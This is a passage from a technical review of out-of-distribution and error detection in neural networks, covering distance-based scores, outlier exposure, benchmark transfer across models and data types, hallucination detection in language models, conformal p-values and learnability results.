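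DDU also detected house numbers poorly in this study, so its low scores may partly reflect a bad fit. DCU is better evidence for the explanation. Its features separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, the best result of any method, but it scored only 0.794 at predicting which corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C the classifier would get wrong, barely above softmax entropy. Postels and colleagues advise against relying purely on distances or densities in feature space when the uncertainty has to track errors.

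### Code from other projects and later years

*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) tested distance on software, using 8,065 pairs of C and C++ functions. Each pair contains a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. A network called CodeBERT learned to tell the flawed versions from the repaired ones, with a test accuracy of 61%. The task is hard because the two versions often differ by only a few characters.

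The researchers took each function's features from an early layer, rescaled them so that no direction dominated, and measured the distance to the features of the nearest training example. They tested three kinds of unfamiliar code: new patterns of repair, projects absent from training, and flaws disclosed in 2024. Distance separated these from familiar code with an average AUROC of 0.739, but it separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.593.

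Distance still had some practical value. When the researchers sorted the test functions into ten equal groups by distance, accuracy fell from 83% in the nearest group to 48% in the farthest. The AUROC was still only 0.593 because most functions lie between these extremes, where accuracy changes less. Distance also tracked a drop in accuracy that confidence barely reflected. The accuracy of a separate large language model trained for the same task fell from 68% on the nearest code to 54% on the farthest, while its average confidence fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78.

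But the kind of code that lay farthest away did not have the most errors. The classifier was 57% accurate on code from 2024, which had an average distance of 0.705, and 52% accurate on code from new projects, which had an average distance of about 0.65. The paper emphasizes this comparison heavily, but the two groups contain only about 240 and 300 functions, so a difference of under six points could easily be chance.

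Comparing types of flaw gives firmer evidence. Functions involving out-of-bounds writes, which put data outside the memory reserved for it, had an average distance of 0.546, and the network classified 72% of them correctly. Functions involving use-after-free flaws, in which a program uses memory it has already released, had almost the same average distance, 0.566, but the network classified 54% of them correctly. Ievtushenko and colleagues suggest that a short extract of code often doesn't show when memory was released. If so, the difficulty comes from having to infer when that happened, which no distance from the training data would reveal.

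Whether a prediction is wrong also depends on which training examples the input is close to. The network wrongly flagged about half of the repaired functions from new projects, which were on average nearer to the centre of the flawed training examples than to the centre of the repaired ones. Across all the repaired test functions, the false alarm rate rose from 9% for those relatively farthest from the flawed examples to 59% for those relatively closest to them. An ordinary codebook distance does not capture this difference, because it is small whenever an input is close to any code.

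### Flagging harmless changes

A classifier that generalises well is unaffected by changes that don't alter the correct label, but a shift detector is supposed to flag them. For example, *ImageNet-R* contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores detect these renditions with AUROCs of about 0.85 to 0.87, but do little better than chance on small covariate shifts. Flagging a rendition helps to catch errors only if the classifier misclassifies it.

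A distance threshold cannot determine in advance which changes are harmless. The ink marks in Anthony and colleagues' skin images do not change the correct diagnosis, but some made the classifier much less accurate. The researchers therefore define unfamiliar inputs separately for each experiment, and argue that setting a fixed boundary would mean assuming a perfect detector.

Training a classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs can make the conflict worse. Outlier exposure adds a set of unfamiliar images to the training data and minimises

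average of [ −ln *p*_y(*x*) ] + *α* × average of [ −(1/*K*) Σₖ ln *p*ₖ(*x*′) ]

The first term is the usual loss on a familiar image *x* with label *y*. The second, weighted by *α*, is smallest when the classifier gives all *K* classes equal probability on an outlier *x*′. If the cat-dog classifier gives an aeroplane a 95% probability of being a dog, the second term is 1.52 for that image, and an even split would reduce it to 0.69. The loss has no term that keeps the classifier confident about a cartoon or a blurry photograph of a dog, which may share features with the outliers.

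This is what happened in Li and colleagues' experiment with outlier exposure, mentioned earlier, where accuracy fell by over 10% under covariate shift and also fell on familiar images. The outliers were small photographs of other classes, and training on them didn't improve detection of handwritten digits, which look very different. Li and colleagues conclude that engineers should decide whether they want to detect a change or generalise over it. They point out that common network designs and training methods are designed to make predictions insensitive to many covariate shifts, which makes those shifts harder to detect from the predictions.

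Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, derive a bound that shows how the conflict arises:

loss under covariate shift ≥ *C* − √(2(*L* − ln *K*)) − 2*d*

Here *L* is the second average in the outlier-exposure loss, computed on the new classes encountered in use. It reaches its minimum, ln *K*, when every prediction is an even split, and the bound is highest at that point. *d* measures how differently classifiers can behave on the new classes and on familiar classes under covariate shift, and *C* is a constant for the given data and type of classifier. If the two kinds of input are very different, *d* is large and the bound is uninformative. The conflict is therefore strongest when new classes resemble altered versions of the familiar ones.

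The same researchers trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and tested their accuracy on images with added noise. They measured detection on six sets of unfamiliar images.

| Training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, noisy images | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, scored by MSP | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Their method | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |

Outlier exposure greatly reduced missed detections and barely changed accuracy on clean images, but it lowered accuracy on noisy images by 15 points. An engineer who checked only the first two figures would overlook that loss. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy on noisy images fell by only 0.1 points, but detection also improved much less, with FPR@95 falling from 58% to 54%.

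Zhang, Feng and colleagues avoid the loss by separating the warning about an unfamiliar input from the prediction. Their network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set. Two distributions can both average 95% for dog, though one is concentrated near 95% and the other is spread widely. Training widens the distribution for outliers but keeps its average close to what the network predicted before. The width can then flag outliers without requiring the classifier to become less confident.

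This avoids much of the loss of accuracy, at least for noise, but it still requires outlier images for training. Neither this nor DAB's separation of its score from its class probabilities shows whether an alarm on a noisy image is useful.

### Combining distance with confidence

The simplest ways of combining distance and confidence have had mixed results, although using both should help if they miss different errors. Gogulapati fitted a logistic regression to predict errors from MSP, entropy and distance. Its AUROC was 0.881, worse than the 0.923 for MSP alone, possibly because the regression was fitted to estimate the probability of an error rather than to rank errors well. When Li and colleagues added a Mahalanobis score to MSP to detect unfamiliar inputs, it helped some networks recognise textures but gave no clear advantage on two other datasets.

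Another option is to give each score its own threshold and accept a prediction only if it passes both. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this on a mix of familiar images and images from new classes. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are right with the share of familiar images that the system accepts and labels correctly. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, adding a nearest-neighbour score to MSP raised F1 from 57.0 to 58.3 on far OOD images, but only from 67.4 to 67.7 on near OOD images.

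Those figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best thresholds using the test data, so adding a second score could never lower the result. In a fairer test, they chose thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data and then tested on handwritten digits. MSP alone scored 24.4. ReAct, which limits unusually large features before computing the logits, scored 24.9, and the two together scored 26.0. Better training helped more than adding a second score. With the improved training recipe, MSP alone reached 70.7 on near OOD images and 61.4 on far ones, partly because the classifier was more accurate.

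The most direct test of distance as an error detector is in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026). The paper evaluates ImageNet classifiers on 77 test sets with covariate shifts: 75 combinations of corruption and severity, the renditions in ImageNet-R, and the natural photographs in ImageNet-A, which are difficult for classifiers. The table gives average AUROCs for telling wrong predictions from right ones with three of the networks. CANARY is Shin and Kim's own method, which combines distance and MSP.

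| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

The Mahalanobis score was worse than chance with one network and respectable with another, so an engineer would have to test it on their own network before relying on it.

Shin and Kim argue that ordinary distances mostly measure how clearly an input belongs to one class, which confidence already reflects. CANARY therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the input's distance to the 100th nearest of those images in the predicted class. It then converts this distance and MSP to a common scale and combines them, giving MSP between 70% and 95% of the weight.

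CANARY's AUROC matched or beat MSP's in 379 of 385 comparisons across five networks, and its largest loss was 0.0002. It is therefore a safe addition, but the average gains in the table are under 0.01, and they are smallest where MSP already works well. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect a confident mistake on an image whose features look typical of the wrong class. For the terrier encoded among the cats, the distance would be small and the confidence high.

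## Do benchmark results carry over to other models and kinds of data?

How well a score detects unfamiliar inputs depends on the network and the kind of data. In Shin and Kim's tests, how well a score detected errors also depended on the network. This makes it hard to choose a detector in advance, because the only results available usually come from other people's networks and images. Several studies from 2026 tested how well such results transfer, and mostly they transferred badly.

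### How a benchmark is built

For ImageNet classifiers, Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark splits ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into 45,000 familiar test images and 5,000 for tuning. The near OOD images come from NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 photographs from 980 classes outside the standard thousand. The far OOD images come from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. A detector scores every image, and the benchmark reports its average AUROC across the datasets in each group.

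The researchers put much of their work into removing shortcuts. For the CIFAR benchmarks, they deleted 1,203 images from one unfamiliar dataset and 1,305 from another because their content overlapped with CIFAR's classes. They also left out two older datasets whose images contain obvious processing artefacts, since a detector could flag those images by the artefacts alone. Methods that train on unfamiliar images must use different classes from those in the test. The first version of OpenOOD didn't always ensure this, so some methods had trained on classes that the test treated as unfamiliar.

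Rankings still change between benchmarks. Among 20 methods that work on an already trained network, the nearest-neighbour score was the best at detecting near OOD images for CIFAR-10, but it came 15th of 19 for ImageNet. ASH, which removes many of a network's feature activations and rescales the rest, rose from 16th to first. The plain Mahalanobis score fell from an AUROC of 0.842 to 0.554, barely above chance. The two benchmarks used different networks, so these results don't show whether the images or the networks caused these changes.

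### Recognising the dataset

A detector can also score well by learning what one unfamiliar dataset looks like. Researchers who tune a detector on unfamiliar images usually test it on other images from the same dataset. A good score then shows that the detector hasn't just memorised individual images, but it may have learned to recognise the dataset. Lee and Kang (2026) measured this effect in *Dataset identity, not novelty* by also testing each detector on a dataset that wasn't used to fit it. The table gives average AUROCs for 11 ImageNet networks and six types of CIFAR-100 network.

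| What was fitted to unfamiliar images | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Weights for all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

The CIFAR-100 detector with weights for all features does very well on the dataset it was fitted to, but on a new dataset it does worse than a score that used no unfamiliar images.

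A two-feature example shows how this happens. Suppose familiar inputs are centred on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, pictures of textures are centred on (3, 0) and pictures of plants on (0, 3). A score fitted to textures simply measures the first feature. It detects new textures with an AUROC of 0.98 and plants with an AUROC of 0.5. Lee and Kang show that the separation lost, in standard deviations, is

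‖Δ‖ (1 − cos *θ*)

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance from the centre of the familiar data to the centre of the new dataset, and *θ* is the angle between the direction of the new dataset and the direction used for fitting. For the plants this is 3 × (1 − 0) = 3. If the plants were centred on (2.1, 2.1) instead, the angle would be 45 degrees, the loss would be 0.9, and the AUROC would be 0.93. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses.

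The loss was largest when the detector's inputs showed which class an image was near. Suppose the familiar animals are cats and dogs, each about 1 from its own class centre and 10 from the other. Lynxes are 4 from the cat centre and 10 from the dog centre, and foxes are the reverse. A detector fitted to lynxes may learn to flag images 4 from the cat centre, which doesn't help it detect foxes. If it sorts the two distances first, lynxes and foxes both become (4, 10), and what it learned from lynxes also works for foxes. In the experiments, sorting the distances reduced the loss from 8.3 to 3.1 points of AUROC on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100.

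This is an argument for codebook distances, because a codebook fitted only to familiar data can't learn to recognise a particular unfamiliar dataset, and its distance doesn't depend on how the codes are labelled. But someone still has to choose its settings. Tuning one constant on the test dataset raised the CIFAR-100 result by 1.5 points, more than DAB's 0.6-point lead over the ensemble on near OOD images. Lee and Kang found no such gain when they chose the constant on the images that OpenOOD sets aside for tuning. This is reassuring for one constant, but DAB has at least three settings.

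### One network design trained in 56 ways

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) collected 56 ResNet-50 networks that were all trained on ImageNet and differed only in training method. Some had trained on distorted or blended images, some on images altered to fool the network, and some with contrastive learning or newer training recipes. They ran 21 detectors on each network and tested them on eight unfamiliar datasets, from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

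No detector was best in every test. SCALE, which rescales a network's activations, had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, so about four other detectors beat it on a typical network. The type of unfamiliar data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than the network or the detector did alone. A detector that works well on one ResNet-50 may therefore be mediocre on another that was trained differently.

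A network's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it detected unfamiliar images, with a rank correlation of 0.04 across all the networks. Among networks up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, about 76%, more accurate ones tended to detect unfamiliar images better, with a correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08. Most of the less accurate networks had trained on images altered to fool them, so this training, rather than accuracy itself, may explain the initial rise. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the later decline to methods such as MixUp, which blends pairs of training images. These methods improve accuracy but compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

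The study gives some support to distance scores. MSP separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified familiar ones with only 0.677. Nearest neighbours achieved 0.891 and 0.840, so it was much better at telling mistakes from unfamiliar images. For networks with advanced training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours and GRAM.

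GRAM, which uses feature statistics from many layers, had an average rank of 6.54 in the newer study, but its steady performance probably depends on which unfamiliar images are tested. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with an ordinary ResNet-50, its AUROC on near OOD images was only 0.617, fourth from last among 19 methods. Its good rank probably comes from the digits and synthetic images that make up a large part of the newer study. An engineer who expects near OOD inputs should give the overall ranking little weight.

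### Detectors that need only class names

A vision-language model such as CLIP encodes images and text in a shared space, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes. Many detectors use the same comparison to find unfamiliar images, and they are called zero-shot because they need no training for the task. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2026) tested seven detectors with CLIP on 17 familiar datasets, including birds, food, satellite images and line drawings. On its worst dataset, each detector accepted at least 89% of the unfamiliar images (measured by FPR@95). In a smaller comparison with three vision-language models, the best detector changed with the model in 7 of 13 settings.

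De la Jara and colleagues explain many of these reversals with two quantities, level and sharpness. The level is an image's similarity to the best-matching class name, and the sharpness is how far this exceeds the image's average similarity to all the names. Maximum concept matching (MCM) applies softmax to the similarities, which discards the level, so MCM depends on sharpness, as MSP does. The maximum logit is equal to the level.

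Whether level or sharpness is more useful depends on the familiar data. On a dataset of 200 bird species, nearly all the information was in the level, and the FPR@95 was 2% for the maximum logit and 23% for MCM. On ImageNet, sharpness was more useful, and MCM did better than the maximum logit. When the familiar data were satellite images, MCM was close to chance because those images don't match any class name sharply.

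Adding outside knowledge made results even less predictable. NegLabel also compares each image with words from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and treats a close match with one of them as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. Compared with MCM, it lowered the FPR@95 by 13 points on ImageNet but raised it by 38 points on handwritten digits. About 90% of the words it selected were the same for every dataset, so it hardly adapted to the familiar data.

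The Mahalanobis score was also inconsistent. It did well when the familiar data formed compact clusters but badly on the broad range of images in ImageNet. The ImageNet result fits its poor result in OpenOOD.

### Tissue images, where distance held up

The best evidence for distance comes from microscope images of tissue. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) applied nine detectors to features from CLIP. In the main tissue test, NCT-CRC, the familiar images showed five types of tissue from the large intestine, such as fat and smooth muscle, and the unfamiliar images showed three other types. CRC-VAL used the same types of tissue from other hospitals and scanners, and GCHTID used stomach tissue. The table gives the AUROCs, with a test on ordinary photographs for comparison.

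| Score | Photographs (iNaturalist) | NCT-CRC | CRC-VAL | GCHTID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.879 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.405 |
| MCM | 0.977 | 0.312 | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| Energy | 0.985 | 0.436 | 0.677 | 0.514 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.931 | 0.796 | 0.708 | 0.535 |

On NCT-CRC, MSP gave the familiar image the higher score in about 70% of pairs. Reversing the score's sign would raise the AUROC to about 0.70 but make it perform badly on photographs, and an engineer would need labelled unfamiliar images to know whether to reverse it. Poor class names can't fully explain the failure, because MSP didn't use them. It used a final layer trained on tissue images.

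The Mahalanobis score remained well above chance on NCT-CRC, and so did four related density scores that Wisell and Sekeh propose. A version of CLIP trained on biomedical images improved every detector, but the density scores still did better than the others. But the Mahalanobis score was only slightly better than energy on CRC-VAL, no detector worked on stomach tissue, and energy was better on all four photograph datasets tested. Each test used only 500 images, so small differences mean little.

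### Brain signals

Distance-based detection did badly on brain signals. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* used scalp electrode recordings made while people rested, or moved or imagined moving a hand, both feet or the tongue. For each person, the researchers trained a network on three of four classes and tested whether recordings of the fourth looked unfamiliar, leaving out each class in turn. The table gives median AUROCs on the three datasets.

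| Method | BNCI2014 | Schirrmeister2017 | Stieger2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.597 | 0.737 | 0.679 |
| Softmax | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.665 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.632 |
| DDU | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.489 |
| DUQ | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.472 |

The researchers point to noise, since familiar signals that are hard to classify can produce as much uncertainty as signals from a new movement. Small datasets may also have hurt DDU, which has to estimate a covariance matrix for each class. Two of the datasets left only about 100 training recordings per class, but DDU was still at chance on the third, which had over three times as many. The result for DUQ is less conclusive because the researchers trained its class centres on top of a finished network instead of together with it.

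More accurate classifiers were clearly better at detection here, unlike in Krumpl and colleagues' study. On Stieger2021, the rank correlation between classification accuracy and detection performance was 0.77 for softmax and 0.83 for Monte Carlo dropout. It was −0.05 for DDU, so its density score didn't improve with classifier accuracy.

Distance scores can still be useful on brain signals when the recording itself changes. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) compared the Mahalanobis score with detectors based on a network's predictions, using recordings altered in several ways. The Mahalanobis score was better when the researchers resampled the signal, shuffled the electrode channels or changed the reference electrode. Those are equipment or set-up faults, and a new movement recorded with the same equipment may change the features much less.

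### Language models

A language model hallucinates when it gives a fluent answer that is false or unsupported by the document it was given. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested whether 46 uncertainty scores could detect hallucinations, using three models from 2023 and four tasks. The Mahalanobis score, fitted to up to 1,000 training examples per task, was among the five worst in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task.

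Agnimo and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. The same model writes both the true and the false answers, so the false ones needn't have unusual features, just as the misclassified terrier had none.

The rankings of the 46 scores also barely carried over between tasks. For a given model, the average agreement was between 0.09 and 0.13 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, so a pair of scores kept the same order on a new task only about 55% of the time. The rankings changed less when the model changed but the task stayed the same, with agreement between 0.30 and 0.71.

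Detection can also fail because of how a text's word features are combined into a single set. A common approach averages them and measures the Mahalanobis distance of the average. *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that two very different texts can have the same average. For example, a text whose words have feature values of −5 and 5 averages zero, as does a text whose words are all at zero, so no distance computed from the averages can separate the two.

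Another kind of distance has worked better. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat the choice of each next word as a classification. For the chosen word *a* and an alternative *b*, they measure how far the features *h* are from the boundary where the model would switch to *b*:

|*z*_a − *z*_b| / ‖*w*_a − *w*_b‖

This distance is the gap between the two logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. A gap of 3 and a length of 2 give a distance of 1.5. The method rescales these distances, averages them over many alternatives and over the whole answer, and flags answers with a small average as possibly wrong. On three sets of reasoning questions, it detected wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.76 for a small Llama model and 0.72 to 0.78 for a small Qwen model. Perplexity, a standard measure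 based on word probabilities, reached 0.63 to 0.73 for Llama and 0.62 to 0.72 for Qwen. The method's advantage can shrink when answers are only a few words long.

This result is weak evidence for codebooks, because the method measures distance from the model's decision boundaries and not from its training data. The researchers avoided using training data partly because the training text of a large language model is enormous and often secret. The same problem would make it hard to build a codebook for such a model.

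### Choosing before the unfamiliar data are known

Engineers can collect a small labelled sample from the setting where the detector will work and measure which detectors do well there. Wisell and Sekeh did this for tissue images, giving a detector with AUROC *A* on the sample a weight of

max(0, 2*A* − 1)

so an AUROC of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.6, and anything at or below chance gives zero. On NCT-CRC, averaging all nine detectors equally gave an AUROC of 0.686, and using the weights raised it to 0.787. The best single detector reached 0.799. Their full system also has language models decide which detectors to run on each image. It reached 0.763, about the same as choosing detectors at random with the same weights (0.766), so almost all the benefit came from measuring the detectors. Fifty labelled images were enough.

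But the sample contained the same three unfamiliar types of tissue as the test. Lee and Kang's results suggest that the weights could therefore look better than they would on a fourth type. It would be safer to measure each detector on several kinds of unfamiliar data and then check the final choice on a kind not used to make it.

De la Jara and colleagues' method needs no unfamiliar examples. It converts an image's level, sharpness and original detector score into percentiles among familiar images, with low percentiles meaning unfamiliar, and keeps the lowest of the three. An image at the 60th percentile for the original score, the 70th for sharpness and the 3rd for level gets a final score of 3, so one low percentile is enough to raise an alarm. This reduced MCM's average FPR@95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. Taking the lowest percentile might also work with a codebook distance and a confidence score,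 though the study tested it only on vision-language models. It would miss an unfamiliar image that looks normal on every measure.

If missing an unfamiliar input would have serious consequences, a detector's worst result matters more than its average. In Wisell and Sekeh's tests with CLIP, energy had an average AUROC of 0.989 on the four sets of photographs and the Mahalanobis score had 0.954, so an engineer with only those results would choose energy. On the three tissue datasets, energy's lowest AUROC was 0.436 and the Mahalanobis score's was 0.535. The Mahalanobis score is safer by this standard, but 0.535 is still close to chance.

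## What can be guaranteed about an alarm based on distance?

A detector with good benchmark results may still do badly on the next kind of unfamiliar input, so an engineer might want a mathematical guarantee instead. The possible guarantees depend on the available data, which include familiar inputs for setting the threshold but not the unfamiliar inputs the system will receive later. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which proposes a detector based on a generative model, concludes that familiar data are enough to limit false alarms, and that a poor model of those data leads to more misses but not more false alarms.

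### Conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that turns any score into a p-value with a proven limit on false alarms. For a codebook distance *s*, it works as follows:

1. Split the familiar data into a training set and a calibration set of *n* inputs.
2. Train the encoder and the codebook on the training set, then leave them unchanged.
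3. Compute the distance of every calibration input.
4. Compute the distance of the new input *x*, and count the calibration inputs that are at least as far from the codebook.
5. Add one to the count and divide by *n* + 1.

*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration inputs with *s*(*x*ᵢ) ≥ *s*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1)

Suppose ten calibration inputs have distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9 and 3.0. If a new input has a distance of 1.6, two calibration inputs are farther away, and the p-value is 3/11, or 0.27. If the distance is 4.5, none are farther away, and the p-value is 1/11, or 0.09.

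This doesn't mean that the second input has a 9% chance of being familiar. It means that at most 9% of familiar inputs would get a p-value this low. If the new input is familiar, it and the ten calibration inputs are eleven draws from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, each of them is equally likely to have the largest distance, so the new input has it with probability 1/11. For any threshold *t*, the same reasoning gives

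probability that *p*(*x*) ≤ *t* is at most *t*, if *x* is familiar

An alarm that goes off at p-values of 0.05 or less therefore flags at most 5% of familiar inputs on average. With ten calibration inputs, it would never go off, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/11. A 5% alarm requires at least 19 calibration inputs, and a 0.1% alarm requires at least 999.

The argument doesn't depend on what the score measures, so it would also work if the score were a random number. An alarm based on that score would flag 5% of familiar inputs and miss 95% of unfamiliar ones. The limit on false alarms also holds under feature collapse. In the earlier toy example, the aeroplane whose encoding was almost the same as a dog's had a distance of about 0.009. All ten calibration inputs have larger distances, so its p-value is 11/11, the highest possible.

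### What the limit on false alarms assumes

The method assumes that the calibration inputs and the new familiar input are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Reusing training inputs for calibration breaks it, since they may lie unusually close to the codebook.

The guarantee also fails if the mix of familiar classes changes. Suppose a threshold flags 2% of cats and 8% of dogs. The overall rate is 5% on a calibration set split evenly between them, but it rises to 7.4% if 90% of later inputs are dogs. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) simulated such changes for a CIFAR-10 classifier and found that the rate shifted by about one percentage point. Even that can add many false alarms, because most inputs are usually familiar. Setting a separate threshold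 for each class makes the overall rate less sensitive to the mix.

Inputs that arrive in sequence are often not independent, and checking many of them makes a false alarm more likely. With a 1% false-alarm rate at each step, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent steps is 63%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) addresses both problems by calibrating a detector on a robot's complete runs instead of single steps. The guarantee limits the probability of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run, if that run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs.

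Even when the inputs are exchangeable, the limit applies only to the false-alarm rate averaged over all the calibration sets that an engineer might have drawn. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) objects that this is a weak guarantee, because a real system uses just one set. In the ten-score example, an alarm for every distance above 3.0 has an expected false-alarm rate of 1/11. But all ten calibration inputs have a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of coming from the nearest 80% of familiar inputs, and the true false-alarm rate would then be over 20%.

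For continuous scores, the true rate follows a Beta(*ℓ*, *n* + 1 − *ℓ*) distribution, where *ℓ* is (*n* + 1)*t* rounded down. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this on photographs of house numbers. They made 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each, aimed for a false-alarm rate of 10%, and measured the actual rate on the remaining half a million images. The rates varied around 10% much as the formula predicts, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Sampling error is therefore minor with 10,000 calibration inputs but serious with ten.

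An engineer can allow for an unlucky calibration set by using a stricter threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a search procedure for finding one. With 999 calibration inputs, lowering the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.041 keeps the true false-alarm rate at or below 5% with at least 90% probability. Bates and colleagues derive adjusted p-values that give this kind of assurance for all thresholds at once, though the adjustment can cause more misses. Novello and colleagues apply the same idea to benchmark results, so that someone certifying a detector can use AUROCs that are unlikely to be too high because of a lucky sample. The adjustment doesn't help if the benchmark contains the wrong kind of unfamiliar input.

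### Why familiar data can't limit misses

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether any algorithm could also guarantee few misses after training only on familiar data. They call detection learnable for a given collection of paired familiar and unfamiliar distributions if some algorithm, with enough familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error that the available detectors can achieve on every pair. The error includes misses, false alarms and wrong labels for familiar inputs.

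If the collection contains every possible pair, detection isn't learnable, because in some pairs the familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose one kind of image makes up 1% of familiar inputs and 10% of unfamiliar ones. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, then 10 in 11 images of this kind are unfamiliar, and a detector should flag them. If only 1 in 1,000 inputs is unfamiliar, about 99% of these images are familiar, and the detector should accept them. The training data look the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from them which decision is right.

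Ruling out overlap isn't enough either. Fang and colleagues prove this for detectors that can sort only up to some maximum number of points into familiar and unfamiliar in every possible way. Standard neural networks have this limit. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Similar theorems hold when AUROC replaces the error rate, so the difficulty isn't only in choosing a threshold.

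In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, a standard result that no learning algorithm can succeed without some assumption about its data. Their theorem shows why it helps little that the number of possible digital images is finite.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose there are 30 kinds of image, and someone picks 20 of them at random to be familiar and makes the other ten unfamiliar. An algorithm gets ten training images, all of different familiar kinds. Ten of the 20 kinds it hasn't seen are familiar and ten are unfamiliar, and the training images contain no clue about which are which. If the detector accepts all 20, it misses every unfamiliar input. If it flags all 20, it flags half of the familiar inputs. When a share *α* of inputs is unfamiliar, the first policy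 has an error of *α* and the second an error of (1 − *α*)/2. Accepting some of the unseen kinds and flagging others does no better on average, so for at least one way of picking the familiar kinds, the expected error is at least

min{ *α*, (1 − *α*)/2 }

The same argument works with *N* training images and 3*N* kinds, so no fixed amount of data is enough if the number of kinds is unlimited. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. If any of them could be familiar or unfamiliar, an algorithm would need more than a third that many training images for the bound not to apply.

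When fewer than a third of inputs are unfamiliar, the bound equals *α*, the error rate of an alarm that never goes off. So without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee a lower error rate than having no alarm.

The theorem assumes that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be arranged in any pattern, that their probability can be concentrated on any of the possible inputs, and that one fixed amount of data must be enough in every case. A codebook relies on the first assumption being false, because it treats an input close to familiar ones as probably familiar. This may be reasonable for photographs, and the theorem doesn't show otherwise. But familiar data alone can't confirm it, because it depends partly on where the unfamiliar inputs lie.

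### Assumptions that make detection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri also look for assumptions under which detection is learnable. They relax the requirement by letting the amount of data needed depend on the distributions. Even then, assuming that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap isn't enough to make detection learnable. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many arrangements of the unfamiliar inputs, and a detector that guards against all of them has to flag too many familiar inputs. This disproves an earlier conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The table gives the main results.

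| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable? | Can one amount of data be enough for all cases? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| A known limit on how abruptly the density of familiar or unfamiliar inputs can change | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
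| The familiar region is convex | Not with two or more dimensions | No |
| The familiar region is convex and its inputs have a probability density | Yes | No |

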